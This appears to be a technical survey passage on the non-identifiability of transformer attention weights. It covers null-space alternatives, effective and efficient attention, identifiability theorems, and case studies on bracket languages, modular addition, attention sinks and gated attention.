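| Weights of position 3 | Direct effect of 1 on 3 | Direct effect of 2 on 3 | Partial correlation of 1 and 3 given 2 | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.45, 0.4 | −0.75 | 1.125 | −0.47 | all three links |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | chain 1 → 2 → 3 |
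| 0.35, 0.05, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.33 | all three links |
| 0.375, 0, 0.625 (limit) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.39 | fork 2 ← 1 → 3 |

The output is 2.25 in every case, so the loss is also the same, but the direct effect of token 1 on token 3 can be negative, zero or positive. The chain and the fork are not Markov equivalent, because the chain makes tokens 1 and 3 independent given token 2, while the fork makes tokens 2 and 3 independent given token 1.

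The example breaks the method's assumption that values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but so does every input longer than the head dimension $d_v$, because more than $d_v$ $d_v$-dimensional value vectors cannot all be orthogonal. So the assumption can hold exactly only on inputs short enough for the head's output to determine its attention weights.

### Removing the part that has no effect

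Brunner and colleagues proposed to split each row of attention into a part that lies in the null space and a part at right angles to it. They call the second part effective attention:

$$A^{\perp}=A-\operatorname{Projection}_{\text{null space of }T}(A),\qquad A^{\perp}T=AT.$$

In the example, (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and (0.35, 0.05, 0.6) have the same effective attention, (0.161, 0.321, 0.482). This removes the ambiguity, but these numbers are just the values 1, 2 and 3 multiplied by the output and divided by 14, the sum of the squared values. Effective attention always depends only on the output and $T$. Of all the rows of numbers that give the output, it has the smallest sum of squares. That choice is convenient, but there is no reason why that row should show which token influenced which.

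The effective weights in the example sum to 0.964 because the projection does not require each row to sum to 1. Effective weights can also be negative. If the values are −1, 2 and 3 and a head attends to them equally, its effective attention is (−0.095, 0.190, 0.286). Brunner and colleagues considered keeping the weights within the range of ordinary attention, but then the part they removed would no longer be exactly the part that has no effect on the head's output. They also suggested that the signs might contain useful information.

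"On Identifiability in Transformers" reports that, on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, BERT's effective attention is identical to its raw attention below 64 tokens and correlates with it less as passages get longer. In the middle layers, raw attention peaks at [SEP], a marker that separates segments of the input, but effective attention does not, so the value vectors mostly cancel the large weights on [SEP]. In one example, attention to the opening marker [CLS] also seemed to disappear.

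Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested this on a larger scale. They trained BERT on five standard language tasks and used a classifier to sort attention matrices by their visual pattern. A "vertical" pattern means that most positions attend to the same few tokens, usually the markers, and a "block" pattern means that tokens attend to others within their own sentence. The shares changed as follows:

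| Task | Vertical, raw | Vertical, effective | Block, raw | Block, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | 27.9% | 11.5% | 4.5% | 32.6% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 31.8% | 13.0% | 3.4% | 25.5% |
| QNLI (question answering) | 27.9% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 29.3% |
| STS-B (similarity) | 35.5% | 13.6% | 4.0% | 36.0% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 17.6% | 14.6% | 38.5% | 33.8% |

SST-2's shares may have changed so little because it is the only one of these tasks with single sentences as inputs, and short inputs have a small null space or none. In the final layer, [SEP] and punctuation lost much of their weight on most tasks, while nouns, verbs and pronouns gained some. Attention to [CLS] hardly changed, unlike in the earlier example. One weakness of the pattern counts is that the classifier was trained on 400 hand-labelled matrices of raw attention, which contain no negative numbers. The results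 are still a good reason not to interpret large weights on [SEP] as links between words.

In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) object that effective attention makes a poor explanation because a mixture with negative weights is hard to interpret. Their alternative, "efficient attention", removes only the null-space changes whose entries sum to zero, so its rows give the same output and still sum to 1. In the example, both rows become (0.208, 0.333, 0.458).

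Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention never has negative weights, but this is false. With values 1, 2 and 3, the row (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) becomes (0.758, 0.333, −0.092). Their induction goes from $n+1$ weights to $n$ by writing the last weight in terms of the others. It assumes that the remaining $n$ weights sum to 1, but they no longer have to. So efficient attention has the same defect they criticise in effective attention, though perhaps less often in practice.

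The experiments used older networks with a single attention layer between an encoder and a decoder, on four text-classification datasets. Replacing raw attention with efficient attention barely changed the predictions, as the algebra guarantees. Replacing each weight $a$ with $1-a$ and projecting the result changed them far more. This confirms that attention affects these networks' output, but it doesn't show that the projected weights identify the right tokens.

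For causal graphs, the projection creates a problem of its own. Applying the formula for $G$ to (0.208, 0.333, 0.458) gives token 1 a direct effect of −0.27 on token 3, and a partial correlation of −0.19 given token 2. Neither original row gave a negative effect. The projection makes the answer unique, but nothing makes it the correct one. (With a causal model one must also project each row over its visible positions only. Otherwise position 2's row, (0.5, 0.5, 0), becomes (0.583, 0.333, 0.083), which includes attention to a later token.)

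### Whether queries and keys can produce the alternatives

The null-space proof covers only the step that mixes the value vectors. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) points out that a head also has to compute the alternative weights from queries and keys. The logarithms of the weights equal the scores, up to a constant in each row. The scores are dot products of $d_k$-dimensional queries and keys, so the rank of the score matrix cannot exceed $d_k$. The head therefore cannot produce alternative weights that require a score matrix of higher rank.

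They tested this on film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review they built 1,000 alternative attention matrices by moving at random within the null space. Every alternative needed a score matrix of full rank, above the limit of 64, so the head could not produce any of them and they are not evidence that its attention is ambiguous. But the experiment does not rule out valid alternatives, because matrices of limited rank form a thin set that random sampling misses, just as random points in a plane miss a given line.

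The three-token example passes the test with one-dimensional keys. Let the query at position 2 be 0 and the query at position 3 be 1, and let the three keys be the logarithms of the desired weights in row 3. Position 2 then attends evenly, and position 3 has exactly the desired weights. If the three token vectors are linearly independent, some $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce these queries and keys without changing the values.

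Counting the free numbers gives a more general answer. For $n$ tokens without a mask, the queries and keys contain $2nd_k$ numbers. Of these, $d_k^2+d_k$ dimensions have no effect on attention: a change of coordinates can cancel between queries and keys, and adding the same vector to every key only adds a constant to each row of scores. The output imposes at most $nd_v$ equations. The number of dimensions left over is at least

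$$2nd_k-nd_v-d_k^2-d_k,$$

which equals $64(n-65)$ when $d_k=d_v=64$. So for all but exceptional queries and keys, a head of this size can produce a continuous family of alternatives once the input has more than 65 tokens, provided the token vectors are linearly independent. This is the same threshold as in the original proof.

The rank limit reduces the freedom considerably. At 128 tokens, it leaves 4,032 dimensions for the whole matrix, half of the 8,064 available when any weights are allowed. At 512 tokens, it leaves an eighth. A causal mask weakens the limit because the scores above the diagonal can take any values.

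The count also fits Bhardwaj and colleagues' proposal to shorten the keys. If keys are at most half as long as value vectors, the expression is never positive, so we would not generally expect other weights to give the same output. Bhardwaj and colleagues postulate this link between short keys and unique weights but do not prove it. They also propose lengthening the value vectors to the full 512 coordinates of a token vector and adding the heads' outputs, which the standard design concatenates. The output could then determine the weights for sequences of up to 512 tokens, regardless of the keys.

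They trained one-layer classifiers with eight heads on ten datasets. These are the test accuracies for five of them:

| Dataset | Standard, keys of length 64 | Standard, keys of length 1 | Long values, keys of length 64 | Long values, keys of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 80.3% | 88.4% | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 65.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| SST (sentiment) | 57.4% | 64.3% | 59.2% | 59.9% |
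| AG News (topics) | 87.0% | 90.6% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Yahoo (topics) | 61.6% | 69.5% | 68.8% | 69.7% |

On all ten datasets, both remedies did better than the standard design with keys of length 64. But these were small models trained from scratch, and keys of length 1 may be enough for classifying sentiment or topics but not for predicting text. With such short keys, every position ranks the tokens in the same order or its reverse. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that harder tasks need longer keys.

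Long value vectors also fell short of their theoretical limit. The trained model's null space was empty only up to about 380 tokens, because the value vectors of related words were not fully independent.

### One set of weight matrices for every text

A trained head uses the same $W_Q$ and $W_K$ for every text, so alternative matrices that give the same output on one text may give a different output on another. Suppose one head produces the row (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) in the example and another produces (0.35, 0.05, 0.6). In a different text, tokens 1 and 3 are the same, but the token between them has the value 2.3. The first head still weights tokens 1 and 3 in the ratio 1:2, which gives them an average of 2.33. The second head still uses the ratio 7:12, which gives an average of 2.26. Mixing in any amount of 2.3 leaves the first output above 2.3 and the second below it, so the two heads give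 different outputs on this text, whatever key each of them gives the new token.

Several recent theorems show that enough inputs remove the ambiguity altogether. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, study one attention layer as a black box. They choose the token vectors and observe a single number computed from the output at the last position. One of their inputs consists of an unusual token followed by $m$ copies of another token. If $r$ is the exponential of the difference between the two tokens' scores, the unusual token gets the weight $r/(m+r)$. If $c$ is the difference between their values, the head's output differs from the repeated token's value by

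$$\frac{c\,r}{m+r}.$$

A single input cannot separate attention from value. With $m=1$, the pair $r=3$, $c=1$ gives 0.75, and so does $r=1$, $c=1.5$. With $m=2$, the two pairs give 0.6 and 0.5, so a second input distinguishes them. For $H$ heads, the output is a sum of $H$ such fractions, and $2H$ different values of $m$ are enough to separate them. Repeating this with other token vectors recovers every head's score matrix and value vector.

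Kim and Kim also prove that if two such layers give the same outputs on all inputs of length three, they have the same heads. Before comparing heads, they merge those with identical score matrices, which always attend in the same way, and drop any merged group whose values cancel. Earlier in the year, *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) had shown that multi-head attention is identifiable if the heads work in mutually orthogonal subspaces, an assumption Kim and Kim do not need.

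*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) studies when two sets of weights give a layer the same full output on every input. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem that answers this question and extends it to rotary position encodings, which are now common in language models and rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. If two layers have the same output on every input, they have the same heads, possibly in a different order. Their weight matrices can differ only by changes that cancel inside the scores and inside the values, so their attention matrices are the same. The theorem requires that all the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads of a layer compute the same scores, which is true of almost every choice of weights.

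The theorems are consistent with the null-space proof, which holds one input fixed. They show that, apart from the exceptional cases, two layers with the same output on every possible input must also have the same attention weights. But a training set contains only some of those inputs. In the first layer, for example, each input vector represents one of finitely many tokens at one of finitely many positions, whereas the theorems allow any vector of real numbers. The next-token loss also doesn't require two models to have the same output at each layer, because other layers can compensate for a difference.

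In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* still listed the identifiability of deep non-linear attention models as an open problem. Konda solved it that October in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) for a simplified architecture with one head per layer and no mask, feed-forward networks or residual stream. For almost all weights in this architecture, the function from inputs to outputs determines the scores in every layer.

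The proof uses inputs whose tokens differ only slightly, by an amount $\varepsilon$. A softmax layer shifts the average of the tokens by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ and shrinks the differences between them to order $\varepsilon^3$. The second layer therefore shifts the average by an amount of order $\varepsilon^6$, the third by $\varepsilon^{18}$ and the fourth by $\varepsilon^{54}$. Because each layer's effect first appears at a different order, one can work out the scores layer by layer. One exception is when a layer attends evenly. Every position then ends up with the same vector, so the attention weights in later layers make no difference.

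The same separation makes the scores of deep layers very hard to measure. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the third layer shifts the average by about $10^{-18}$. Konda tested a three-layer model with small query and key weights, in which the outputs respond to 52 independent directions of change in the weights. Only 40 of these were detectable in double-precision arithmetic, and the other 12 belonged to the third layer. In a smaller model with a single unknown weight, raising the output noise from about $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-7}$ increased the typical error in the estimated weight from 0.5% to 131%. These experiments used hand-picked weights close to the point where the layers stop responding to differences between tokens. Residual connections can counteract that loss of response, and Konda leaves open how sensitive trained networks are.

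## How layers and heads can exchange work at equal loss

All layers and heads contribute to each prediction, and the next-token loss depends only on the prediction. If one head stops supplying a piece of information and another supplies it instead, the loss can stay exactly the same. Two models can therefore predict equally well even if their parameters differ and their attention matrices differ on every text. Four small constructions show how this works, and some trained networks behave in similar ways.

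### A last layer that adds nothing

Suppose we add a layer on top of a transformer that already minimises the next-token loss, and set the new layer's output matrix $H$ and the last matrix of its feed-forward network to zero. The new layer adds zero to the residual stream at every position, so the model makes the same predictions as before on every text. But the layer still computes an attention matrix from its own $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which can take any values without affecting the loss.

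For a single text, if the keys are long enough and the vectors entering the layer are linearly independent, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can be chosen to produce any table of positive attention weights that the mask allows. Under the formula of Rohekar and colleagues, these tables include one for every linear causal model that follows text order and whose total effects are all positive. They take their graphs from the last layer's attention, but whenever the earlier layers are enough to reach the minimum loss, the last layer's attention need not encode anything.

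Weight decay would make the last layer less arbitrary but no more informative. As long as $H$ is zero, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ don't affect the loss, so weight decay shrinks both towards zero. The head ends up attending evenly, which gives the same chain for every text.

Wen et al. report trained networks in which attention is similarly beside the point. They trained a four-layer transformer to copy a string of brackets, so that the correct output at each position is the bracket already there. The residual stream holds that bracket from the start, and the task needs no attention. The network scored above 96%, yet in one example several layers had attention patterns that looked meaningful. One layer attended to closing brackets, for instance, and another to particular bracket types. None of these patterns helps with copying. (Copying is a different task from next-token prediction, where a model usually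 has to bring information from earlier positions. The example is about how easily a tidy pattern can mislead, and does not establish how common idle layers are in language models.)

### Fetching a token late or copying it early

Suppose every token is +1 or −1. The first two are fair coin flips, and each later token repeats the one two places before it with probability 0.9. To predict the next token, a model needs the token just before the current one. The lowest possible loss is 0.325 nats per token after the second.

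Consider two models, each with two layers and one head per layer. In the "late" model the first layer does nothing, and the last layer's head attends to the previous position. In the "early" model the first layer's head attends to the previous position and writes what it finds there into spare coordinates of the residual stream. The last layer's head then attends only to its own position, where the copied token is waiting. With four tokens, the last-layer attention matrices approach

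$$A_{\text{late}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_{\text{early}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A softmax only approaches these tables, but both models can reach the minimum loss exactly with finite scores. If a head gives more than half its weight to the right position, the sign of its output matches the token it needs, whatever the other tokens are. A feed-forward network can turn that sign into exactly +1 or −1, and the model can then predict 0.9 and 0.1. (At the first position there is no previous token, and the position vector lets the model predict one half for each value.)

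In the limit, the early model has $AA^{\top}=I$, the case described earlier in which the method classifies every pair of tokens as independent, although tokens two places apart in the texts have a correlation of 0.8. The result hardly depends on the limit. If every position after the first gives itself a weight of 0.98 and spreads the rest evenly over earlier positions, the method finds no correlation above 0.021, which is too small for Fisher's test to detect even with a sample size of 1,000.

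The late model does no better, even though its attention follows the real dependence. Position 1 can attend only to itself, and position 2 also attends only to position 1, so the first two rows of $A_{\text{late}}$ are identical. $AA^{\top}$ therefore gives tokens 1 and 2 a correlation of 1 and every other pair a correlation of 0. But in the texts, tokens 1 and 2 are independent and token 3 depends on token 1. Relabelling each row with the token it predicts, so that row 2 stands for token 3, links tokens 2 and 3 instead, which are also independent.

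### Two heads with the same values

The outputs of a layer's heads add up. If two heads have the same value matrix and the same output matrix, together they contribute

$$A_1VH+A_2VH=(A_1+A_2)VH,$$

so only the sum of their attention matrices affects the prediction. Take the three-token example from the previous section, and suppose that both heads start with the row that gave a chain, (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). Now change it to (0.35, 0.05, 0.6) in one head and (0.15, 0.45, 0.4) in the other. The sum is the same, but the direct effect of token 1 on token 3 goes from 0 in both heads to 0.5 in one and −0.75 in the other.

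With a single head, these rows gave the same output only because the values were 1, 2 and 3. Here the output stays the same for any value vectors, so the attention weights can vary without changing it even when the text is short and there is no null space.

The exchange can also be exact across all texts up to a fixed length. If the position vectors occupy their own coordinates and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ use only those, each head has the same attention matrix on every text. With enough dimensions in the key vectors, the head can have either set of attention weights. Kim and Kim's theorem does not rule this out, because it allows arbitrary input vectors, whereas the position coordinates here are the same for every text.

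The construction is special, because there is no particular reason for two heads trained from random starting weights to end up with identical value and output matrices. It is still a problem for anyone who builds one graph per head, as the Intel group does. Averaging the two heads' weights would remove the ambiguity here, but heads generally have different values, and averaging their weights is then not justified in the same way.

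### Two tokens that carry the same information

Suppose token 1 is a fair coin flip, token 2 always repeats it, and token 3 matches token 1 with probability 0.9. When a model predicts token 3, its head at position 2 can give weight $1-w$ to token 1 and $w$ to token 2. If the value vectors do not depend on position, every $w$ gives the same predictions on all texts that can occur, but not on a text in which tokens 1 and 2 differ.

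The correlation that the method assigns to tokens 1 and 2 is

$$r_{12}=\frac{1-w}{\sqrt{(1-w)^2+w^2}}.$$

This is 0.99 for $w=0.1$, 0.71 for $w=0.5$ and 0.11 for $w=0.9$. In the texts the two tokens always agree.

A perfect estimate of the independences in the texts would not solve the problem, because faithfulness fails. Once either token 1 or token 2 is known, the other adds nothing about token 3. No causal graph implies both independences while still linking token 3 to the others. A constraint-based algorithm would delete the links from tokens 1 and 2 to token 3, leaving token 3 unconnected even though it depends strongly on both.

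Natural languages often have this kind of redundancy. In the Spanish *la casa blanca* ("the white house"), the article and the noun both mark the feminine gender that the adjective needs, so a model could attend to either. But in phrases like *el agua fría* ("the cold water"), the noun is feminine but takes the article *el*, so a model that relied only on the article would sometimes choose the wrong ending.

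### Spare capacity and near-minimal loss

These exchanges require spare capacity, such as a layer with nothing to do or a second head with the same values. A model with one layer and one head cannot copy a token in one layer and use it in a later one. It also cannot attend evenly on long texts where each token repeats the one two places back, because an even average would not show which token came just before the current one. A smaller model therefore has fewer minimisers, but its attention matrix need not be unique. In that example, any weight above one half on the previous token allows perfect prediction.

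Training also stops at a loss slightly above the minimum, which makes more attention matrices acceptable. In the repeated coin flip example, suppose token 2 differs from token 1 in one text out of a thousand. A model that uses token 2 where it should use token 1 then has a loss of 0.3268 nats on token 3, compared with a minimum of 0.3251. A difference of 0.0017 nats on a single token would be easy to miss.

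None of this shows which solutions training tends to find. It may nearly always find the ones with informative attention, even though other minimisers exist. Experiments on small artificial tasks give some evidence, because we know what structure to look for in those tasks.

### Balanced brackets

Wen et al. used Dyck languages, which consist of strings of balanced brackets of several types, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". They limited nesting to a maximum depth. At each step, a new bracket opens with probability $q$, and otherwise the most recent open bracket closes. However, a bracket must open when none is open, and one must close at the maximum depth.

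A program would normally process such a string with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when the matching closing bracket arrives. The top of the stack is always the last unmatched opening bracket, which determines which closing bracket can come next. One would expect a transformer's attention to go to that bracket, and Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang reported heads with stack-like patterns in 2020.

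Wen et al. proved that optimal prediction requires something much weaker. They considered two-layer models in which the first layer supplies only each bracket's type and depth. Let $k_o$ and $k_c$ be the second layer's keys for an opening bracket and the closing bracket that matches it, and let $q_x$ and $q_y$ be the queries at any two closing brackets that leave some other bracket open. The balance condition is

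$$(q_x-q_y)\cdot(k_o-k_c)=0.$$

The gap between the scores of an opening bracket and its partner is therefore the same for every such query. Their attention weights then always have the same ratio, so suitable value vectors can make their contributions cancel. Suppose a model has read "[()" after a start marker. If it gives "(" a weight of 0.3 and ")" a weight of 0.15, and the value vector of ")" is −2 times that of "(", the pair's contributions cancel, leaving only those of the start marker and the unmatched "[".

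The condition is necessary because a string can contain any number of matched pairs. If each pair left a small remainder, enough pairs would outweigh everything else in the normalised output, and the model could no longer identify the last unmatched bracket. The proof assumes that normalisation does not remove any bracket's value vector. If the first-layer vectors are linearly independent, the condition is also sufficient, in the sense that some choice of value vectors and feed-forward network predicts perfectly at every length. The experiments use the usual next-token loss, but the theorem uses squared error because the usual loss can reach its minimum on brackets only with infinite weights.

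Completely even attention satisfies the balance condition. The first layer can find the depth by averaging, because the ratio of opening minus closing brackets to the single start marker equals the depth. In the second layer, matched pairs cancel as long as their value vectors are opposite. Wen et al. confirmed this by training models with attention fixed to be even, which reached over 99% accuracy. The Intel group's method would extract the same chain from such a model for every string, even though the strings have nested structure and the model predicts them almost perfectly.

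There is an approximate version of the theorem for models that come close to the minimum. Under it, a matched pair's contribution can be at most a constant divided by the length $N$ of the text, relative to the size of the head's output on a short comparison string. But the theorem requires the loss to be within

$$\left(\frac{q(1-q)}{k^2}\right)^{N}\varepsilon$$

of optimal, where $k$ is the number of bracket types and $\varepsilon$ is small. With two types, $q=0.5$ and 40 tokens, the factor in front of $\varepsilon$ is about $7\times10^{-49}$, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. The bound is so strict because it has to guarantee good predictions on even the rarest string. For realistic training, then, the theorem hardly restricts attention.

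Wen et al. trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and nesting up to 4 deep. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. Wen et al. judged that most of the attention patterns were not stack-like, and illustrated this with heat maps. The patterns changed with the learning rate, the position vectors and the random starting weights.

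They also measured the distance between the attention matrices of different runs by adding up the squared differences between entries. The first three rows of the table are for one string of 16 brackets, averaged over 40 random starts. The last two use a slightly different architecture and 40 strings of 19 brackets.

| Model | Average distance between runs, last layer | Distance between random attention matrices |
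|---|---|---|
| Two layers, with position vectors | 2.20 | 2.85 |
| Two layers, without position vectors | 2.27 | 2.85 |
| Two layers, first layer supplies only type and depth | 0.24 | 2.85 |
| Two layers, altered architecture | 7.72 | 3.33 |
| Three layers, altered architecture | 24.06 | 3.33 |

Distances can exceed the random figure because random rows spread their weight over many tokens and so resemble each other. Two rows that each focus on one token, but not the same one, have a distance of 2, so the largest possible total for these strings is about 38. The last layers of the three-layer models differed by a large part of this maximum. The first layers of the same networks spread their attention almost evenly and barely differed (0.07).

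When Wen et al. fixed what the first layer supplied, the second layer's attention became much more consistent between runs (0.24 in the third row), which they attribute to the constraint on the architecture. This fits the idea that attention varies less when layers cannot exchange work. But the patterns were still mostly not stack-like, so attention can be consistent between runs without recording the brackets' structure.

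The trained models did differ in a way that their training loss failed to capture. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, models that violated the balance condition more tended to have lower accuracy. Adding a training penalty for changing the predictions when matched brackets came before a string reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. (In a second experiment, on unfinished strings, violations no longer predicted accuracy, but the penalty still helped.)

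Wen et al. also prove a result in the opposite direction, that models that do different things can share a component. Any transformer can be approximated by deleting weights from a sufficiently wide random transformer with four times as many layers. Since some of those layers need only pass their input along, two different transformers can have approximations that share any one chosen weight matrix, and inspecting that matrix alone would not distinguish the approximations.

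### Clock and pizza

Another well-studied task is modular addition, in which a network receives two numbers and must give their sum modulo $p$, as on a clock face. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports two methods that small transformers seemed to use for $p=59$.

Both begin by placing the numbers on a circle. With $p=12$, the number 10 sits at 300° and 3 sits at 90°. The "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier in 2023, adds the angles to get 390°, or 30°, which is the position of 1. To do this with coordinates, a network has to multiply them:

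$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Attention can provide the multiplication, because attention weights computed from one token multiply the value vectors of another.

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. In the example, their midpoint lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°, and doubling the angle gives 30° again. A feed-forward network can approximate the doubling with absolute values. Averaging requires only constant attention, with the same weights whatever the numbers are.

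The pizza algorithm has trouble with opposite points. On a 12-point circle, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. When $p$ is odd, no two points are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones still cause errors. Using several circles with different spacings reduces these errors. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a clock network kept 100%.

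The difference also appears in the score that a network gives to each candidate answer $c$. With $w=2\pi k/p$ for a whole number $k$, the two algorithms predict

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

After Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%. (They established the doubling step by checking the feed-forward network's output on all inputs, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes, and treated its inner workings as a black box.)

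To move between the two cases, they mixed a constant attention matrix with the learned one in varying proportions. Networks with little learned attention tended to use the pizza algorithm, and those with more switched to the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention before they switched. All the runs in this comparison reached 100% validation accuracy. Many other networks also reached 100% without placing the numbers on circles. Among networks that solved the task, only about 34% of those with one layer had circular embeddings, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones did.

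Zhong and colleagues imposed the constant attention, but a standard transformer can reproduce it by setting $W_Q$ to zero. Each of the two numbers then gets a weight of 0.5 instead of 1, and larger value vectors can make up the difference. Each sum has one right answer, so the lowest possible loss is zero, and any network that is right on every pair can approach zero loss by scaling up its final matrix. Constant and input-dependent attention can therefore both come arbitrarily close to the minimum in the same architecture.

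McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later disputed how different the two algorithms are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), they argue that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem gives a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. In their account, each circle narrows the answer to a set of similar candidates, and several circles together identify it. They accept that very different low-level circuits can implement this method.

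In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that the circuits differ much. In one clock and one pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, they examined the inputs to the feed-forward neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as expected for a pizza network. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with constant and with trainable attention had very similar distributions of the inputs that most strongly activate each neuron. The statistical distance between these two distributions was 0.024, while their distances from the distribution for networks that simply add the two embeddings were 0.097 and 0.124. The researchers conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

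That conclusion is stronger than the measurements alone support. The difference between constant and trainable attention was small but statistically significant, and the analysis assumes that neurons follow a simple sinusoidal form. The question also seems to be still open. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) still cites clock and pizza as evidence that one task has several algorithmic solutions, though it mentions the proposed unification.

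A network can add correctly with an attention matrix that never changes, whether or not clock and pizza are distinct. If they are distinct, networks can solve the same task but use attention differently. If they are the same, networks with constant and with trainable attention carry out the same computation. Constant attention weights do not encode how the answer depends on the numbers being added. When all pairs of numbers are equally likely, the answer is independent of each number alone, but the two together determine it completely.

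## Language models with similar loss and different attention

Attention may have less room to vary in language models than in models trained on brackets or modular sums. The ideal test would train one architecture several times on the same text until every run reached the same loss, then compare the attention matrices. Few experiments do this. Many also change the architecture, or compare losses that are close but not equal, which makes them weaker evidence. Papers often report the loss as perplexity, the exponential of the next-token loss, so a perplexity of 10.1 is a loss of 2.31 nats.

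### Attention sinks

The weights in each row of an attention matrix sum to 1, so a head must always attend to some token. If no earlier token is useful, the head can still keep its output small by giving most of its weight to a token with a small value vector. In language models this is usually the first token, which every position can attend to. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

Suppose the first token's value vector is zero and a position gives that token the weight $w$. The remaining $1-w$ goes to other tokens in proportions $b_j$ that sum to 1. The head's output is then

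$$z=w\cdot 0+\sum_{j\ge2}(1-w)\,b_j\,v_j=(1-w)\sum_{j\ge2} b_j\,v_j.$$

A weight of 0.9 on the sink shrinks the output to a tenth, whatever the first token happens to be.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how attention sinks arise in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the early layers, this moves the token's vector towards a particular direction. A feed-forward network (in Llama 2 7B, the one in the second layer) amplifies vectors that point that way and writes huge values into a few coordinates of the residual stream. In the seven models tested, at least 98.4% of the vocabulary triggered these huge values in first position, but rarely did so in later positions.

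The huge values persist because later layers only add to the residual stream. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. Since a few coordinates dominate the first token's vector, the rescaled vector is almost the same for every text, and so is its key. In a sink head, the queries from other positions match this key better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens, so the first token gets the highest score.

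They also trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, most of them on 100 billion tokens, changing one setting at a time. The sink ratio is roughly the share of heads that put a large part of their attention on the first token.

| Change from the baseline | Architecture | Perplexity | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| training loss from positions 1,024 to 4,096 only | same | 10.1 | 13.0% |
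| GeLU in the feed-forward networks | changed | 10.1 | 69.3% |
| a gate on each head's output | changed | 10.1 | 6.4% |
| optimiser setting β₂ = 0.999 | same | 10.7 | 20.9% |
| learning rate halved | same | 10.7 | 31.8% |
| learning rate never lowered | same | 10.7 | 56.8% |

The last three rows come closest to the ideal test. These models have the same architecture, training data and perplexity, but their sink ratios range from 20.9% to 56.8%. Rounding could hide a difference in loss of at most about 0.01 nats. But all three have a loss about 0.06 nats higher than the baseline, so they are not the best solutions this architecture can reach. The paper also gives only one figure per setting, without the spread between repeated runs.

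The model in the second row matches the baseline's perplexity with far fewer sinks. It learned only from predictions with at least about a thousand tokens of context. A model that predicted perfectly at every position would minimise both this loss and the baseline's, so the change does not rule out the baseline's ideal solution. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, because they let a head ignore distant text.

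### Gates that replace sinks

If a sink's function is to turn down a head's output, a model with another way to do this should not need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the vector at the current position:

$$Z'=Z\odot\sigma(XW_\theta),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In the example above, a gate of 0.1 and attention weights $b_j$ give exactly the same output as a weight of 0.9 on a token with value zero. The computation is the same, but the attention matrix is different.

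The main models have 15 billion parameters, 2.54 billion of them active for each token, and were trained on 400 billion tokens. Without gates, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in layer 21. With a separate gate for every coordinate of every head's output, these shares fell to 4.8% and 4%. Perplexity also fell, from 6.026 to 5.761, which is a drop in loss of 0.045 nats. The gates added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for extra heads only lowered perplexity to 5.953.

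The gated model is better than the baseline and has a different architecture, so two of the gated versions make a closer comparison. One shares its gates across all heads, and the other has a single gate per head. Their perplexities are 5.801 and 5.792, a difference of 0.0016 nats in loss, but the first token receives 30.1% of the attention in one and 7.3% in the other.

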